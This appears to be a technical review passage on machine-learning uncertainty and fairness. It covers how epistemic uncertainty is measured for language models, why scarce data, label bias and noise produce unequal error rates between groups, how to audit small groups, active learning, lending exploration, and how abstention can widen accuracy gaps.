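Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, tested whether common methods still measure epistemic uncertainty when a question has several right answers. They grouped answers with the same meaning and compared the model's probabilities p with the correct ones, p*:

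cross-entropy of p* and p = entropy of p* + divergence of p from p*

The left side is total uncertainty. The entropy of p* is the aleatoric part, because it would remain even if the model were perfect, and the divergence is the epistemic part. Unlike the entropy split for ensembles, this split requires knowing the correct probabilities. Tomov and colleagues estimated them by counting how often English Wikipedia connected each answer with the question. For a question about an essential component of the "fire triangle", for example, they counted heat 31 times, fuel 32 times and oxygen 25 times.

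The next table gives the range of scores across six language models. A score is the chance that, of two questions, the one with the higher estimate really has the higher epistemic uncertainty. Random guessing would score 0.5. The ensemble combined three different language models.

| Method | One right answer | Several right answers, MAQA* | Several right answers, AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy and related measures of the output | 0.69–0.91 | 0.49–0.62 | 0.56–0.67 |
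| Probes of internal activations | 0.65–0.80 | 0.56–0.65 | 0.56–0.62 |
| Disagreement in an ensemble | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

The results in the first column are good because high entropy guarantees high epistemic uncertainty when there is one right answer. The correct probability of that answer is 1, so the epistemic uncertainty is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to it. If the model divides its probability equally among three answers, the right one gets at most a third, and the epistemic uncertainty is at least log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits.

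Low entropy is less conclusive, because a model can assign a high probability to a wrong answer. But if that probability is 95%, the model's loss on the question is at least 3.0 (using natural logarithms), so a model with an average loss of 0.3 over all questions can make such errors on at most a tenth of them. When a model's average loss is low, low entropy usually means that its answer is correct. Ensembles work for the same reason. The disagreement among their members can never exceed the entropy of their average prediction, so high disagreement also implies high entropy.

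This reasoning fails when a question has several right answers. If a model is asked to name one part of the fire triangle and gives a third of its probability each to heat, fuel and oxygen, it is almost exactly right. The same split between 3 July, 15 June and 1 January for someone's birthday reflects missing knowledge. No formula that uses only the probabilities can distinguish the two cases. Tomov and colleagues prove this for any set of probabilities. The correct probabilities may match the model's, in which case its epistemic uncertainty is zero, or they may be concentrated entirely on the answer to which the model gives the lowest probability.

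Ensembles have the same problem. Suppose one member always answers "heat", another "fuel" and a third "oxygen". Their disagreement, which is the measured epistemic uncertainty, is 1.6 bits, the maximum for three answers. Yet their average prediction is within 0.01 bits of the Wikipedia figures, so its real epistemic uncertainty is close to zero. There is no such proof for probes. They did poorly in the experiment, but a better probe might do well.

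The experiment also sets a strict standard for knowledge, since a model's answers must match the frequencies in Wikipedia. A model that always answers "heat" is never wrong about the fire triangle, but it has high epistemic uncertainty by this standard. In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish between two failures, confidence that does not match correctness and answers that cover too little of the valid range. The low scores in the table could partly reflect the second failure, which matters less to someone who wants one correct answer. The proof applies to both, as the comparison with the birthdays shows.

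Probes succeeded in the study by Ahdritz and colleagues but failed in the one by Tomov and colleagues. These results are compatible because the first set of probes had to recognise whether a token was predictable at all, while the second had to estimate how far a model's probabilities were from the correct ones. A probe that could do only the first task would still be useful, because entropy is a good guide to epistemic uncertainty once it is clear that a question has one right answer.

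A user can sometimes turn an open question into one with a single answer by giving more detail. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts uncertainty as epistemic if asking the user for clarification would reduce it. For example, "Which medication should I take for type 2 diabetes?" has several good answers until the model learns more about the patient. If the model still gives conflicting answers after that, a lack of knowledge about the treatment becomes a more likely explanation.

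## Whether scarcity explains unequal errors

A language model invents birthdays because its training text lacks the right ones. Scarcity is a less certain explanation when a model makes more errors on one group of people than on another. The group's outcomes may be harder to predict, its recorded answers may be wrong, or the type of model may suit other people better. Testing steps 4 and 5 of the chain requires separating these causes.

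### Variance, bias and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a group's expected error into three parts:

error = noise + bias + variance

To define them, imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a fresh sample of people. Variance is how much the predictions for a person differ from one sample to the next. Bias is how far the typical prediction lies from the best one that anyone could make from the same features. Noise is the error that even the best prediction would have. With squared loss, each part is an average squared distance and the three simply add up. (Yes-or-no decisions need weights on the terms, because a model that usually gets someone wrong can get them right when its prediction happens to change.)

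Suppose outcomes average 0 in group A and 1 in group B, with a noise variance of 1 in both. A model that estimates B's average from ten members of B has no bias and a variance of 0.1, so its expected squared error on B is 1.1. A second model must predict the same number for everyone and is trained on those ten people plus 10,000 from A. It predicts almost exactly 0, so its variance is negligible, but its squared bias on B is about 1 and its expected squared error on B is about 2. Adding 90 people from B reduces the first model's error to 1.01 but hardly changes the second model's error.

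Variance corresponds to the part of epistemic uncertainty that more data of the same kind reduces. A more flexible model can reduce bias, but an ensemble usually doesn't detect it because its members share the same bias. Noise corresponds to aleatoric uncertainty, which only new kinds of measurements can reduce.

Chen and colleagues tested how far adding data would reduce the difference in error rates between groups. On the Adult census records, their model missed high earners more often among women than among men. This gap shrank by 40% when they increased the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people. Too little data therefore caused much of the gap at 1,000 people, although they varied the size of the whole dataset, not the number of women alone. From fitted curves, they predict that a gap of about four percentage points would remain with unlimited data.

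On Adult, the model's total error rate was higher for men, even though they outnumber women two to one. One method estimated the noise at 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women. The likely reason is that only 11% of the women earn over $50,000, so predicting that a woman does not is nearly always correct.

Group size was also a poor guide to error in a study of 25,879 intensive-care patients, in which Chen and colleagues predicted deaths from clinical notes. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, although they made up 3.4% of the data and White patients made up 70.8%.

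Averaging the predictions of several networks reduces variance, so it should help most where errors come from variance. *FAIR-Ensemble* (2023) reports that averaging helped the worst-served groups most. But *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* (2024) reports that averaging can also make error rates less equal between groups, so variance cannot be the whole explanation.

### Scattered errors and errors that lean one way

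A high error rate is not necessarily unfair in the sense of step 5, because errors can fall in both directions. Suppose 40% of group B has a disease and a model learns this rate from medical records. The table gives the range that would contain 95% of the model's estimates if the records are correct, and the range if they miss one case in five.

| People from B in the training data | Correct records | One case in five missed |
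|---|---|---|
| 25 | 21% to 59% | 14% to 50% |
| 400 | 35% to 45% | 27% to 37% |
| 10,000 | 39.0% to 41.0% | 31.1% to 32.9% |

When the records are correct, an estimate from a small sample is about as likely to be too high as too low, so scarcity makes it unreliable without favouring either diagnosis. When the records miss cases, the estimates converge on 32%, and more data only brings them closer to that figure.

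This does little to help the patients of a single hospital, whose model learns from one sample. If the rate for B in that sample happens to be 25%, the model will underestimate the risk for everyone in B until someone retrains it. But models at other hospitals with small samples would err in other directions, whereas a shared fault in record-keeping would harm B at all of them.

Scarcity can also push errors in one direction when it is combined with a particular method. Partial pooling, for instance, pulls a small group's estimate towards everyone else's. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) describes a similar effect of random errors in a feature. Suppose the outcome equals a feature that averages 1 in a majority group with two thirds of the people and 4 in a minority group with the rest, with a variance of 1 within each group. If measuring the feature adds noise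 with a variance of 1, a regression gives it a slope of 3/4 instead of 1. Predictions are then 0.25 too high on average for the majority and 0.5 too low for the minority, whose error is larger because it lies further from the overall average. More data in the same proportions would not reduce these average errors, but adding group membership as a feature would remove them.

### Chest X-rays of women and men

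The best-known medical evidence for the scarcity explanation is *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020). Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues trained networks to recognise 14 chest diseases in X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They varied the proportion of women in the training data from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points, while keeping the number of images and the number of cases of each disease the same. They repeated this on 20 random splits of the data and measured the AUC, which is the chance that a network scores an image with the disease higher than one without it.

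Larrazabal and colleagues found that networks trained on X-rays from one sex did worse on the other. Even when a sex made up a quarter of the training data, the average AUC for it was significantly lower than after balanced training. Raising its share from half to all of the data brought no significant gain. They found the same tendency with two other network designs and in CheXpert, another collection of X-rays. Since they held the amount of data fixed, their results are good evidence that a shortage of women in the training data causes errors on women.

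A later reanalysis showed that scarcity does not necessarily explain the gaps found in practice. *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias for Chest X-ray* (Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2023) used one image per patient because some patients in these collections have more than 80. The proportion of women in the training data still mattered, strongly for some diseases. But for collapsed lungs in the NIH data, networks did better on men even when they had trained only on women, and in CheXpert the trend was reversed.

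One suspected cause of the gaps was breast tissue, which can obscure part of the lungs. Weng and colleagues cropped out the lower two fifths of each image, and the gaps remained. They also trained networks on one collection and tested them on the other. The large gap for collapsed lungs appeared only on NIH test images, whichever collection the networks were trained on. The cause is therefore more likely to be something in the NIH data than anatomy, possibly wrong labels. Software produced the labels from written reports, and it can mislabel "no change from previous" as healthy.

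More recent studies mostly report correlations. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found worse results for women and for the youngest and oldest patients, all of whom were underrepresented in the training data. Scarcity would produce this pattern, but disease may also look different at different ages.

### Removing a group from the training data

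Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, ran a broader test on eight combinations of a dataset and a personal attribute. They removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data, left the test data unchanged, and ran each experiment ten times. Their main measure is the gap in true positive rates, calculated as the advantaged group's rate minus the disadvantaged group's. A true positive rate is the share of people with the positive outcome, such as a high income or a disease, whom the model classifies correctly. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change from the complete data.

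| Dataset and group removed | None removed | 20% | 80% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income), women | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.21* |
| Adult (income), unmarried people | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29* |
| COMPAS (reoffending), African Americans | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Crime (violent crime rate), non-white communities | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Folktables (employment), non-white people | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
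| German (credit risk), people aged 25 or under | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| NIH (chest X-rays), women | 0.01 | 0.04* | 0.03 | 0.06* |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin conditions), dark skin | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Complete removal significantly widened the gap in only two cases, both involving women. In the Adult dataset, the share of high-earning women whom the model recognised fell from 53% to 41%. This may be because a model trained without women cannot learn to use the data's "wife" category. Removing unmarried people narrowed the gap. Only 7% of them earn over $50,000, compared with 45% of married people, so a model trained on married people alone predicts high incomes more readily for everyone.

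Removing 80% of a group never had a significant effect on this measure, but removing 20% did in the NIH data, which suggests that chance differences between runs account for part of these small changes.

The results are weaker evidence against scarcity than they may seem. In the German credit data, the gap varied so much between runs that a real change of five points could easily go undetected in ten of them. The results also depend on the measure. For dark skin in Fitzpatrick17k, removing only a fifth of the images moved the gap in balanced accuracy, which also counts false alarms, from −0.01 to 0.03, a significant change. Ceccon and colleagues themselves warn against using their findings to justify neglecting inclusion. Still, for most pairings, a model trained without any members of the group did about as well on that group as one trained with them, which is hard to reconcile with the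 view that scarcity is the usual cause of unequal errors.

### Why faces gave a different result

By contrast, removing African faces from a face recognition network's training data nearly tripled its error rate on them. To explain such differences, *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a group's share of the training data matters only if the model represents its members differently from other people with the same correct answer.

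One example is a network that sorts red and green handwritten digits into odd and even. Training it on only one colour doesn't reduce its accuracy on the other, but leaving out the digits above five greatly reduces its accuracy on them, because learning that 3 is odd doesn't help it classify 7.

Alloula and colleagues also prove a limit on the effect for a model whose internal representation stays fixed. Take two versions of its final layer, trained with different shares of a group. If no set of representations is more than ε more probable for one group than for the other, given the correct answer, then

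change in the group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

In one set of experiments on real data, a group's share of the training data mattered more when the model's representations of the groups were further apart. An X-ray model was equally accurate for older patients whether or not it had trained on any. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had not trained on any from that source. Differences between kinds of image usually mattered more than differences between kinds of people.

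Face recognition probably resembles the digits above five, although Alloula and colleagues did not test it. The network has to tell a group's members apart, and the details that distinguish them may differ from those that distinguish other people. A model of income or disease predicts the same thing for everyone, and what it learns from one group often carries over to others. The type of model also matters. Most of Ceccon and colleagues' main results come from logistic regression, which has few parameters and therefore little variance when trained on thousands of examples.

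The two bodies of evidence are more consistent for groups that are scarce but not absent. In the face experiments, halving a group's share lowered accuracy for that group by about one point or less.

### Wrong labels and confident errors

Label bias (systematic error in the recorded answers for one group) had much larger effects. Ceccon and colleagues kept everyone in the training data but changed some of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative, as if a hospital had overlooked illness in women. They left the test labels unchanged. The last column of the table gives the AUC of a model that guesses a person's group from the other features, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

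| Dataset and group | Gap with original labels | 20% flipped | All flipped | How well other features reveal the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, women | 0.08 | 0.21* | 0.55* | 0.93 |
| Adult, unmarried people | 0.36 | 0.43* | 0.63* | 0.99 |
| COMPAS, African Americans | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Crime, non-white communities | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.67* | 0.98 |
| Folktables, non-white people | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
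| German, people aged 25 or under | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.25* | 0.79 |
| NIH, women | 0.01 | 0.09* | 0.48* | 1.00 |
| Fitzpatrick17k, dark skin | 0.09 | 0.16* | 0.28* | 0.89 |

In the Adult dataset, flipping a fifth of the positive labels for women widened the gap as much as removing every woman. In the NIH data, flipping all the positive labels for women widened the gap to 0.48, eight times the gap after removing every woman.

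The gap grew most where other features predict group membership, because the model can then apply what it learned from the wrong labels to that group alone. In COMPAS, those features predict group membership poorly, and the model got much worse for both groups. With all the labels flipped, it recognised 7% of the African American defendants who did not reoffend, down from 68%, and 22% of the white defendants who did not reoffend, down from 85%. The gap barely changed, so a stable gap does not show that the model is working properly.

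When 20% of the labels were flipped, leaving the group out gave a smaller gap than including it in six of the eight pairings. The clearest case was unmarried people in Adult, where leaving them out reduced the gap by 0.13, but doing so had also helped with the original labels. In the other five cases, the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. These results suggest only that adding badly labelled examples of a group may not help it.

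Epistemic uncertainty estimates do little to reveal such errors. In the earlier example, 10,000 records that miss one case in five give an estimated rate of 32%, with a posterior standard deviation of about half a percentage point, so the true rate of 40% is some 17 standard deviations away. An ensemble trained on the same records would not reveal the error either. Partly wrong labels may look like noise and raise the aleatoric estimate, but not when every positive label is flipped. A test set with the same faulty labels would also fail to reveal the problem.

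*From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) infers from similar rates of disagreement among radiologists that label noise is probably not a major cause of the gaps in CheXpert. The similar rates are reasonable evidence against random mistakes, but they don't rule out shared ones, because radiologists who overlook the same signs in the same patients do not disagree.

### Equalising only the errors due to ignorance

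Some researchers want definitions of fairness to distinguish between kinds of error. Kuzucu and colleagues compared groups by their average uncertainty. In *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination*, Ali, Lahoti and Gummadi (2021) propose equalising error rates only for errors that come from epistemic uncertainty and disregarding errors that come from noise.

Their method first trains many classifiers that are almost equally accurate but as different as possible. A person's case is ambiguous if any two classifiers disagree about it, and errors on ambiguous cases count as epistemic. The system then picks one classifier at random for each decision, using probabilities that equalize the groups' expected error rates on ambiguous cases. When all the classifiers agree about a person, the decision is the same whichever one is picked.

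Ali and colleagues argue that the usual methods, which equalise total errors, can change decisions about people whose cases are clear. In artificial data they built to show the problem, equalising all false positives cut accuracy from 89% to 77%, while their method kept it at 89%. On records of police stops in New York, the usual method cut accuracy from 75% to 65%.

The results for COMPAS are less favourable. The most accurate classifier wrongly predicted reoffending 19 percentage points more often for Black defendants than for white defendants. These are the gaps in false positive rates when half of the defendants counted as ambiguous:

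| Method | Everyone | Ambiguous cases | Cases on which all classifiers agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate classifier | 19 points | 11 points | 24 points |
| Ali and colleagues' method | 14 points | 1 point | 24 points |

The method worked as designed but left most of the inequality in place. A conventional method reduced the overall gap to two points and kept accuracy at 66%, so there was little loss of accuracy to avoid.

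Whether the remaining 24 points are excusable depends on the range of models tested. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that agreement among classifiers implies noise only if the classifiers come from a sufficiently rich family of models. Their main experiments used linear classifiers, which may all agree because none of them can represent the right rule. The share of defendants found to be ambiguous also depended on how thoroughly they searched for disagreement, rising from 12% with a quick search to 50% with a slower one. The same person's error can therefore count as aleatoric after a quick search and epistemic after a slower one.

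Label bias is a further difficulty. Ali and colleagues showed that their ambiguous regions change little when they flip labels at random, but if the flips all went in one direction, every classifier would learn the same mistake. If police arrest Black people more readily than others for the same conduct, the classifiers will agree, and the method will treat the resulting errors as noise.

Chen and colleagues point out that measuring more about people can reduce even true noise. Among managers and executives in the Adult dataset, their model missed 41% of the high-earning women and 16% of the high-earning men, possibly because the recorded features explain managers' pay better for men. If so, adding more people with the same features would not fix the problem, but whoever chose the features could have chosen others. Under a rule that ignores noise, they would not be held responsible for that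 choice.

### An auditor's uncertainty about a small group

A model's uncertainty about a person differs from an auditor's uncertainty about how often the model is wrong for a group. The auditor's depends on the number of people tested, whatever the model learned from. If the model is wrong about a proportion p of n people, an approximate 95% confidence interval for its true error rate is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

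Suppose a model is wrong about 15 of 100 people from a small group and 1,000 of 10,000 from a large one. The error rates are 15% and 10%, with 95% confidence intervals of 8% to 22% and 9.4% to 10.6%. The model's true error rate for the small group could be about twice its rate for the large group, or slightly lower. If the small group's observed rate stayed at 15%, we would need a sample of about 200 people from that group for its interval to exclude 10%.

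Testing more people narrows this interval but doesn't improve the model's predictions. Both kinds of uncertainty tend to be high for the same groups, because developers often split one dataset into training and test sets. A group with 1,000 members in the whole dataset has only 100 in a test set that holds a tenth of the data.

Even a large test set can leave a model's detection rate uncertain. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) tested a model for enlarged hearts on 9,127 X-rays of women and 13,134 of men. The model detected 46% of cases in women and 48% in men, with margins of error of three and two percentage points. The margins are this wide because only X-rays of people with the condition count towards these rates.

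Many audits ignore this and flag any gap above a fixed size, such as 20 percentage points. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* explains that this produces false alarms for small groups and misses real differences in large ones. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) instead tests whether chance could explain the gap, using a Bayesian calculation for small groups. It applies the test to the rate of favourable decisions and calculates how extreme a group's treatment must be before an auditor can detect it. For example, if a model refuses half of the population, an auditor can detect harsher treatment of a group of ten only if the model refuses at least nine of its members.

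Some groups are too small for a significance test to detect even the most extreme difference in treatment. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if a model refuses 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members, all refused, before the difference is statistically significant. A model that refused all 20 members of a smaller group would pass the test, because chance alone would produce that result about 12% of the time.

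## Collecting data, reweighting and withholding predictions

Developers who know that a model is uncertain about a group can collect more data on it, give its examples more weight in training, or withhold predictions about its members. All three responses depend on step 3 of the chain, because if measured epistemic uncertainty is high for the wrong people, developers will collect the wrong data and withhold the wrong predictions.

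### Asking for the most useful labels

Labels are often the expensive part of a dataset. A hospital may have a million X-rays but only enough radiologists' time to label 10,000. In active learning, developers train a model on a few labelled examples, pay for labels on the unlabelled examples it is most uncertain about, then retrain and repeat.

This should find members of scarce groups even if nobody has recorded who belongs to which group. Take the earlier two-group example, with ten people from B and 10,000 from A. One more labelled person from a group reduces the variance of that group's estimated rate by an average of

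m(1 − m)/(n + 3)²

where m is the estimated rate and n the number of people so far. That is about 0.0008 for B and 0.0000000009 for A, so a label from B removes about 900,000 times as much epistemic uncertainty. Ranking people by total uncertainty would work less well, because much of it is noise.

Liu, Dvijotham and colleagues (2023), in *Pushing the Accuracy-Group Robustness Frontier with Introspective Self-play*, worked out how much of a dataset a scarce group should supply. They started from the error formula of Rolf and colleagues, in which part of a group's error shrinks with its own count, raised to the power −p. If the only aim is a low average error across the population, each group's share of a dataset of fixed size should be proportional to

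(γ × c)^(1/(p + 1))

where γ is the group's share of the population and c measures how hard the group is to learn. With p = 0.5 and two equally difficult groups, one with 10% of the population should supply 19% of the data. If that group is four times as hard to learn, it should supply 37%. Developers who also care about the worst-served group should go further still.

### Confidence without data

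Active learning can miss a scarce group if the model relies on a misleading correlation. Liu and colleagues illustrated this with 5,000 artificial data points in two classes, each with one large cluster and one tiny cluster of fewer than five points. An ordinary ensemble had low variance along the boundary between the classes, even in regions with no training data. The networks could separate the large clusters along a single direction, so their internal representations discarded the other direction, in which the tiny clusters stood apart. The networks therefore represented unfamiliar points as if they were familiar, which kept the ensemble's uncertainty about them low.

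Their remedy is to also train the network to predict whether an example belongs to an underrepresented group, so that it has to keep the features that distinguish those examples. If nobody has recorded the groups, developers can train several models on different parts of the data and pick out the examples that models handle much worse when they haven't trained on them.

Liu and colleagues tested this on US census records and on online comments, some of them toxic. The scarce groups were high earners who were women or non-white, and comments that mentioned particular identities. Each method chose about half of the available data over eight rounds. The table shows the share of scarce-group examples that each method found and the final model's accuracy on its worst group.

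| How the method chose examples | Group labels used | Census, found | Census, worst group | Comments, found | Comments, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | Yes | 47.5% | 65.9% | 55.6% | 49.0% |
| Uncertainty, model reweighted by group | Yes | 79.7% | 76.1% | 85.7% | 48.2% |
| Uncertainty, model with second task | Yes | 90.7% | 77.4% | 90.5% | 50.6% |
| Uncertainty, ordinary model | No | 79.1% | 65.8% | 85.2% | 53.9% |
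| Uncertainty, model with second task | No | 83.9% | 75.3% | 86.7% | 59.7% |

Ordinary active learning selected far more examples from the scarce groups than random choice did, so misleading correlations made the method less effective here but did not remove its advantage. The results may somewhat overstate that advantage, because they use whichever uncertainty score worked best on each dataset. On the census records, the extra examples did not improve worst-group accuracy.

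The likely reason is how the final models were trained after the data was collected. Liu and colleagues gave extra weight to underrepresented examples in this training. They identified those examples by group labels after random choice, but had to guess them from the model's training errors after ordinary active learning. The reweighted model found almost the same share of the scarce groups as the ordinary one, and with group labels its final accuracy was ten points higher. Finding a group's examples is therefore not enough if the final training makes poor use of them. The new examples also have to be labelled correctly, since Ceccon and colleagues found that adding badly labelled examples of a group may not help it.

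### Loans that nobody made

A lender can find out whether an applicant would repay only by making the loan, so a lender that refuses everyone from a group gets no new repayment labels for that group. More data would reduce the model's uncertainty about the group, but the lender's own decisions prevent that data from existing.

Suppose a bank earns $200 when a borrower repays a loan and loses $800 when the borrower doesn't. Lending is profitable on average if the chance of repayment is above 80%. Seven of the ten borrowers from a small group have repaid. With a uniform prior, the bank's estimate for the group is 67%, so it refuses all further applicants from the group. There is a 16% chance that the group's true rate is above 80%, but the bank will never find out because it no longer collects repayment data on the group.

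In *Active Learning and Epistemic Defenses of Fairness*, Nair uses active learning to argue that a model may gain more information if a lender selects more people from the group with more missing outcomes. Nair calls the argument epistemic rather than moral, since even a lender that cared only about accurate predictions could have a reason to favour that group.

That reason is stronger when more people will apply in the future. In the example, the bank would lose about $13,300 on average by making 100 test loans. Knowing the group's exact rate would be worth about $8 for each later applicant, so the bank could recover that loss only if at least about 1,700 more people applied. The argument is therefore weakest for very small groups, and a lender that tests them anyway needs a moral or legal reason.

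*Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* describes a simple rule of this kind. The bank approves a loan if

estimated chance of repayment + margin of error > threshold

For the small group, the margin at 95% confidence is about 26 percentage points, so the total is 92% and the bank approves the loan. For a larger group in which 667 of 1,000 borrowers repaid, the estimate is also 67%, but the margin is only three points, so the bank refuses. The paper argues that people from a minority should not suffer for a model's uncertainty, especially if past exclusion caused it. It distinguishes the rule from affirmative action because the rule depends on uncertainty instead of group membership.

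But the rule treats two people with the same estimated chance of repayment differently, and the experiment can harm either of them. An applicant from the larger group goes without a loan that an equally promising applicant gets. An applicant from the small group who can't repay ends up in debt, while the bank and later applicants benefit from what the bank has learned. The paper acknowledges that decisions made during such an experiment could break discrimination law even if they lead to a better policy later. If the bank chooses test applicants at random, people with identical applications also get different answers. The benefits can take a long time to arrive. In a 2020 study by Kilbertus and colleagues that the paper cites, policies with random exploration did not overtake fixed ones until the 50th round of decisions.

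The paper's simulations give little support for targeting uncertainty. Over ten quarters of artificial loan applications, a bank that chose its test borrowers at random did about as well as one that chose people whose margin of error crossed the threshold. When the repayment records were biased, the fairest and most profitable method made no test loans and instead added the estimated results of refused loans to its training objective. It is unclear why this worked, because the published objective rewards refusing a likely repayer, while the paper's definition of utility counts such a refusal as a loss.

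### Withholding uncertain predictions

Abstention means withholding a prediction when its uncertainty exceeds a set limit, usually so that a person can decide instead. It relies on step 4 of the chain. If uncertain predictions are wrong more often, the remaining ones will be more accurate on average, but the improvement may mainly benefit groups the model already served well.

Suppose a model makes predictions about 900 people from group A and 100 from group B, and its developers withhold the less confident ones.

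| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before abstention | 810 of 900 (90%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 870 of 1,000 (87%) |
| Correct among withheld predictions | 222 of 300 (74%) | 29 of 50 (58%) | 251 of 350 (72%) |
| Correct among remaining predictions | 588 of 600 (98%) | 31 of 50 (62%) | 619 of 650 (95%) |

Average accuracy rises from 87% to 95%, while the gap between the groups widens from 30 points to 36. The model's confidence predicts its errors well in group A but hardly at all in group B. If only 28 of the 50 remaining predictions for B had been correct, accuracy for B would have fallen to 56%, and the average would still have risen to 95%.

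Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found this pattern in five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. They chose datasets in which networks were known to rely on misleading correlations. Abstention raised average accuracy in all five. In CelebA, where the network sorted celebrity photographs by hair colour, abstention lowered accuracy for the worst-served group. In three other datasets, accuracy for that group rose at some levels of abstention and fell at others. In MultiNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, withholding half the predictions raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst.

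One of the datasets shows how serious confident errors can be. Doctors often treat fluid around the lungs with a chest tube, so a network can learn to recognise the tube instead of the fluid. It may then be confidently wrong about patients who have fluid but no tube, including some whom doctors have not yet diagnosed or treated.

To explain when abstention helps, Jones and colleagues define a prediction's confidence as

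½ × log(p/(1 − p))

where p is the probability of the predicted answer. A prediction's margin is its confidence if it is correct, and minus its confidence if it is wrong. With a threshold of 1, the model withholds every prediction with p below 0.88, and the remaining accuracy depends on how many margins are above 1 and how many are below −1.

They prove that when margins have a symmetric distribution with suitably shaped tails, such as a bell curve, abstention raises accuracy for a group that starts above 50% and lowers it for a group that starts below 50%, where the model is usually wrong. With a standard deviation of 1 and a threshold of 1, accuracy rises from 90% to 98% in one group and falls from 40% to 32% in another. Abstention can also narrow a gap. A group that starts at 70% rises to 83%, which reduces its gap with the first group from 20 points to 15.

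Most of these experiments measured confidence with a single model's output probabilities. Monte Carlo dropout gave similar results, so running the network many times did not reveal the confident errors.

### Reweighting and the quality of uncertainty estimates

If abstention magnifies differences in accuracy, developers can try to remove those differences first. Jones and colleagues did this with group DRO, a training method that gives extra weight to whichever group has the highest loss. The resulting models were similarly accurate for all groups, and abstention then improved accuracy for each one. Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, unlike Stone and colleagues' loss, which weights examples by their uncertainty.

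Training for equal accuracy can also make uncertainty estimates worse. In *Evaluating the Fairness of Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimates in Medical Image Analysis*, Mehta, Shui and Arbel (2023) compared ordinary training, training on balanced data and group DRO. They tracked the accuracy gap between two groups as they withheld a growing share of the most uncertain predictions. If the uncertainty estimates are good for both groups, the gap should shrink and accuracy rise.

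In one task, networks classified skin lesions in patients aged 60 or over and in younger patients. With ordinary training, the accuracy gap between the groups was wide at first and shrank as Mehta and colleagues withheld uncertain predictions. The network made more mistakes on one age group but was usually uncertain about those mistakes. Balancing the data narrowed the initial gap but lowered accuracy for both groups, and the gap then widened as they withheld predictions. For dermatofibroma, a rare type of lesion, withholding uncertain predictions lowered accuracy for one age group.

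They found a similar trade-off when networks outlined brain tumours, with small tumours as the underrepresented group. For the whole tumour, balancing narrowed the initial performance gap between the groups, but withholding predictions for uncertain parts of the image then widened it. For two regions within the tumour, the gap did not widen, but performance fell for both groups.

Mehta and colleagues balanced the data by discarding images, so the smaller training set may also have contributed to the worse uncertainty estimates. The balanced set had a quarter fewer images than the ordinary one for skin, and 60 instead of 198 for tumours. A network trained on only 60 images may estimate uncertainty poorly however balanced they are. The uncertainty score was total entropy, so the results can't be used to tell whether the epistemic part got worse.

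Group DRO used all the images, but it left a wide initial gap in the skin task, and the overall gap grew slightly as they withheld predictions. This doesn't contradict the results of Jones and colleagues, because group DRO had made their models about equally accurate for every group.

*Uncertainty Estimation for Debiased Models* (Kuzmin, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2023) tested more fairness methods on text. One task was predicting people's professions from their biographies, with men and women as the groups. Two of the methods reduced accuracy by only 0.9% and 1.5%, but they increased a measure of the errors that remain at different levels of abstention by more than 25% and by 34%.

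Much of the loss of reliability from removing stereotypes disappeared on test data with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. In the ordinary test data, a model that assumes nurses are women is often right, so removing the stereotype makes it look less reliable. Even on the ordinary data, one method made the model fairer without making abstention less effective. It reweights the training examples so that every combination of group and profession counts equally.

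Abstention can also change which model is fairest. Kuzmin and colleagues replaced the most uncertain predictions with the correct answers to simulate handing them to a person who never makes mistakes. With no replacements, a method that equalises the groups' training losses was about as fair as the other fairness methods. Once they replaced more than about 15% of the predictions, that method was less fair than the model with no fairness training. Developers should therefore compare models at the level of abstention they plan to use.

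### A warning instead of a missing prediction

A person who takes over an uncertain case may not make a better decision than the model. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compare abstention, which hides the uncertain prediction from a loan officer or judge, with what they call selective friction, which shows it with a yellow flag that warns of the uncertainty. The study applies UK law to two hypothetical systems, one for consumer credit and one for predicting reoffending.

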